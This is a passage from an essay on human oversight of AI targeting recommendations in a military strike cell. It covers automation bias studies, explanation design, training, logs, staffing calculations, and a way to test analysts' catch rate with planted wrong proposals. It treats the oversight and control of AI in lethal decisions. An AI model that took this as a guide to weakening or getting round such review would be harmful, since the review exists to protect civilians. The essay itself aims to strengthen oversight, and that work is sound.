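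Romeo and Conti found that explanations of an AI's output can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. In a randomised study described in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. In the cell, software that explains its score by highlighting the long tubes and the phone could give the analyst two seemingly good reasons to believe a false conclusion.

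Explanations are more useful when they let people check the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites one study in which people relied less on wrong answers if they saw part of the AI's solution, and less still if they saw all of it. The equivalent for the cell would be to list the intelligence behind each proposal, with its date and source, so that the analyst could open it and compare it with the video.

The wording of the advice also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions remained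 unbiased.

In the cell, the screen could list "long tubes" and "phone once used by a mortar crew" next to "no weapon seen" and "ditch newly dug", without recommending a strike. The analyst would have to do more of the thinking, which is the purpose but takes time. An analyst may also read an empty column of evidence against a strike as proof that there is no such evidence, so the column should state what the software searched for and what it could not detect.

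### Training, workload and the right to refuse

Analysts can learn how a system tends to fail by practising on its mistakes, such as pipes it misidentified as mortars. The sepsis article recommends training clinicians with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. More general training about cognitive bias has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies of such training, neither involving AI. Mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after the training in a randomised trial, but it didn't help medical students in the other study.

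Experience with the task itself offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
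|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so a commander shouldn't assume that experienced analysts will notice bad suggestions. Training on the software's failures also has to continue, because an update may fix its errors with pipes but introduce new ones with farm trailers.

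The evidence for limiting workload is mixed. Earlier reviews cited by Romeo and Conti blamed heavy workload and time pressure for automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the findings on time pressure as inconsistent. A limit might not make analysts more sceptical, but it would give them time to open the second drone's footage, which they can't do in eight seconds.

None of this helps if the analyst is afraid to say no. The article on overreliance argues that organisations that treat AI as authoritative encourage people to think oversight is unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Both points suggest that the rules around refusal matter, but they don't show how much changing those rules would raise the catch rate.

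*Beyond Automation* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act exempts military systems, but an army could adopt the same rule. In the cell, any analyst could stop a strike that can wait, the commander could overrule the analyst only after looking at the evidence, and refusals would not count against anyone's promotion. Some valid targets would escape as a result. If analysts started to refuse carelessly, the cell would notice when they rejected test proposals it knew to be valid.

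### Logs

A log should record the software version, the analyst's first judgment, the score, the evidence the analyst opened, the final decision and the reason. Boardman and McNeish recommend recording who is responsible for the effects of an AI system, reviewing its behaviour afterwards and building a culture in which people report mistakes. Although logs can't save the farmers, they could give the cell some of the feedback it lacks, provided somebody goes back to find out what was on the truck.

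Logs of every click also give analysts a reason to look busy. If investigators punish short reviews, analysts will leave files open for 20 minutes without necessarily reading them. Investigators can use the logs to find out why a mistake happened, but the logs are poor evidence of how hard anyone thought. The main burden is staff time, since the logs are useful only if someone reads them.

### Three ways to divide the work

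These measures improve a review that already exists. Three broader proposals concern which decisions people should make, and when.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that people should make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects values such as physical safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does after launch. The designers first work through scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians, including scenarios in which things go wrong, and mark where values conflict. They then choose a pattern of teamwork for each conflict. In one pattern, people settle the question beforehand, for example by forbidding a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians. In another, the machine works alone until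 a person sees that a moral question has come up and takes over. Finally, the designers test the team in simulation and ask whether people felt in control, had the time and knowledge to decide, and still thought afterwards that the team's conduct was right.

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried some of this with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with unarmed, dog-shaped robots after an explosion. Some of the soldiers thought human control was important but didn't want the extra work, such as approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. A test with eight people and unarmed robots can't show whether the method would prevent wrong strikes, but the complaint about workload is a reason to be cautious about simply adding approvals. The researchers then added a requirement to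 limit communication load to the next version of the design, and suggested settling more in advance as one way to meet it.

Devitt takes this further with "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. They are meant for systems that act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to follow. A commander, lawyers, engineers and other experts would work through possible missions in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow them. The commander would then sign a directive that the machine could not depart from. It would set out:

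- what the system can do, and the terrain and weather in which it may operate
- the missions it may carry out, and the law that applies
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, and what to do with damaged machines
- the records the system must keep for later review.

For drones over the farming valley, a directive might forbid attacks within 300 metres of a school, require a second source to confirm any target identified by its tubes, and expire after an hour. Devitt argues that an army that considers an autonomous weapon justified should have to write down why and within what limits, but doesn't endorse any particular weapon. Hepworth and colleagues also prefer this kind of command, because they think the usual idea of meaningful human control leads to micro-managing robots.

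As Devitt acknowledges, advance care directives in medicine have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not foresee. War is no more predictable than illness. Machines are easier to restrict than illnesses, so a directive may work well for a torpedo or a tunnel-rescue robot. But it would work less well in the valley example if ceasefire talks opened ten minutes after launch.

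Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that operators of opaque AI should have a role similar to that of combat dog handlers. A handler can't see inside a dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and decides when to let it off the leash. Operators would take part in the AI system's training, try to trick or break it, halt a strike they considered too dangerous, and help repair and retrain it after a mission. They would also be responsible for what the system did.

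The comparison has limits, several of which Wood points out. Software can spread one mistake across a whole fleet, and it fails because of bad data or jamming instead of fear. Soldiers may also grow too fond of a machine they ought to be ready to lose. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program instead of the vehicle, so that the partner survives if the vehicle is lost. A harder problem is that an update can change the software overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog. What a handler learned from last month's version may not apply to this month's, and confidence that comes from familiarity can become automation bias. Wood presents the approach as a sketch for soldiers and officials to develop, not as a tested method.

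| Proposal | Main human task | How it could fail at the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Van Diggelen's methods | Make every moral decision, beforehand or at the time | Nobody takes over, because the software shows a mortar team and not civilians |
| Advance control directives | Set binding limits before launch | Nobody thought of irrigation pipes |
| Humans as handlers | Know the system well enough to hold it back | Pipes never came up in training, or an update changed how the software treats them |

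The strike cell could use all three approaches. Van Diggelen's scenarios would help it decide which strikes need a person at the last moment, a directive would set the limits that nobody should reconsider under pressure, and analysts who had tried to fool the software would be better at doubting it. Each approach depends on someone having thought of the pipes or being able to see them.

### Draft procedures for a 90-second decision

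Some units can't wait for a new design. The Cove published five draft procedures for Australian officers who may have only 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has proposed.

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
2. Staff flag a proposal if its data come from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has changed recently.
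3. A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians, or those that a partner has recommended.
4. The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
5. Every such strike leaves a record of the model, the score, the checks and any flags, for review by the unit and its parent formation.

The article offers these as examples for units to try on exercise and gives no test results. The legal officer's question about independent evidence seems the most valuable, because nobody can answer it by repeating the score. Reading numbers aloud takes little effort but could become a ritual, much as the operators Bainbridge described could copy down readings without noticing what they were. The flag adds paperwork and a later review but doesn't stop a strike. That seems too weak when the strike could wait.

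Lack of time is the main difficulty. In the article's opening scene, the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six seconds for each of the five questions. The last question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. If there is a good answer and the target isn't about to kill anyone, the commander should take the ten seconds.

### Staffing the cell

Reviewing 300 proposals a day at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. If an analyst can do six hours of careful work in a day, the cell needs about 17 analysts on duty, or about 34 if two analysts review each proposal independently. To operate seven days a week and give each analyst two days off, the cell would have to employ about 24 analysts for single reviews or 48 for double reviews.

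The benefit of the second review depends on whether the analysts miss different errors. Suppose that 30 of the 300 proposals are wrong, that each analyst catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones, and that either analyst can reject a proposal. If their mistakes are independent, a typical day looks like this.

| | One review | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts on duty | 17 | 34 |
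| Wrong proposals that get through | 12 | About 5 |
| Right proposals rejected | About 14 | About 26 |

Leaving aside the cost of staff, the earlier veto inequality shows that the second review is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a missed target. But the second analyst must not see the first one's answer, and should ideally have different data. If both rely on the same phone record, the cell pays for 17 more people and gains very little.

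The commander can also become the bottleneck. About 270 proposals would remain after a single review, and the commander would need nine hours to spend two minutes on each. The cell would need another officer with authority to approve strikes.

An army may not have 17 analysts to spare. With ten, the cell has 60 hours a day for review, enough for 180 proposals. The commander could shorten each review to 12 minutes or let the 120 least important proposals lapse. Letting them lapse is safer unless a test shows that 12 minutes is enough. It also makes the effect of the shortage visible to the superiors who could send more staff.

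### Testing the cell, and what to do if it fails

To measure its catch rate in the way described earlier, the cell could slip in five known-wrong proposals a day for ten days. The 50 extra reviews would take about 17 hours in total. If the analysts reject 30, the catch rate is 60%. The 95% interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50),

or roughly 46% to 74%. The cell might therefore catch fewer than half of such errors or nearly three-quarters. With 17 analysts, each would see only about three of the test proposals, so the result is a measure of the cell and not a fair way to rank individuals. It also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones.

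Now suppose that the analysts reject only five of the 50. Their catch rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method suited to small samples, of about 4% to 21%, so the low rate is unlikely to be due to chance. At that rate, if 30 real proposals a day are wrong, the analysts approve about 27 of them.

The commander should immediately stop all strikes that rely on this review, unless they cannot be delayed. Strikes could continue where somebody outside the review has confirmed the target from a source the software did not use. Automatic defence against incoming rockets could also continue. The commander should also tell superiors that earlier approvals were less reliable than everyone assumed, and have staff re-examine recent strikes, starting with those near homes.

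The next step is to find out why the analysts missed the other 45. If the logs show that they never opened the second drone's footage, they probably need fewer proposals or a rule that they judge the footage before seeing the software's score. If they watched the footage and still saw a mortar, they need practice telling pipes from mortars, or a colleague who knows the district. If they wrote "not a mortar" and changed their minds on seeing the score, the commander should ask them privately whether they trusted the software too much or were afraid to contradict it. If nothing in the file could have revealed the error, the analysts weren't at fault and the cell needs another source.

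The cell should then repeat the test with 50 new errors, against a pass mark that the commander set before seeing the results. If the catch rate is still near 10%, the commander should stop counting the review as a safeguard. The cell should then keep using the software to propose strikes only if tests on the targets in question, in the places in question, show that it is accurate enough without the review.
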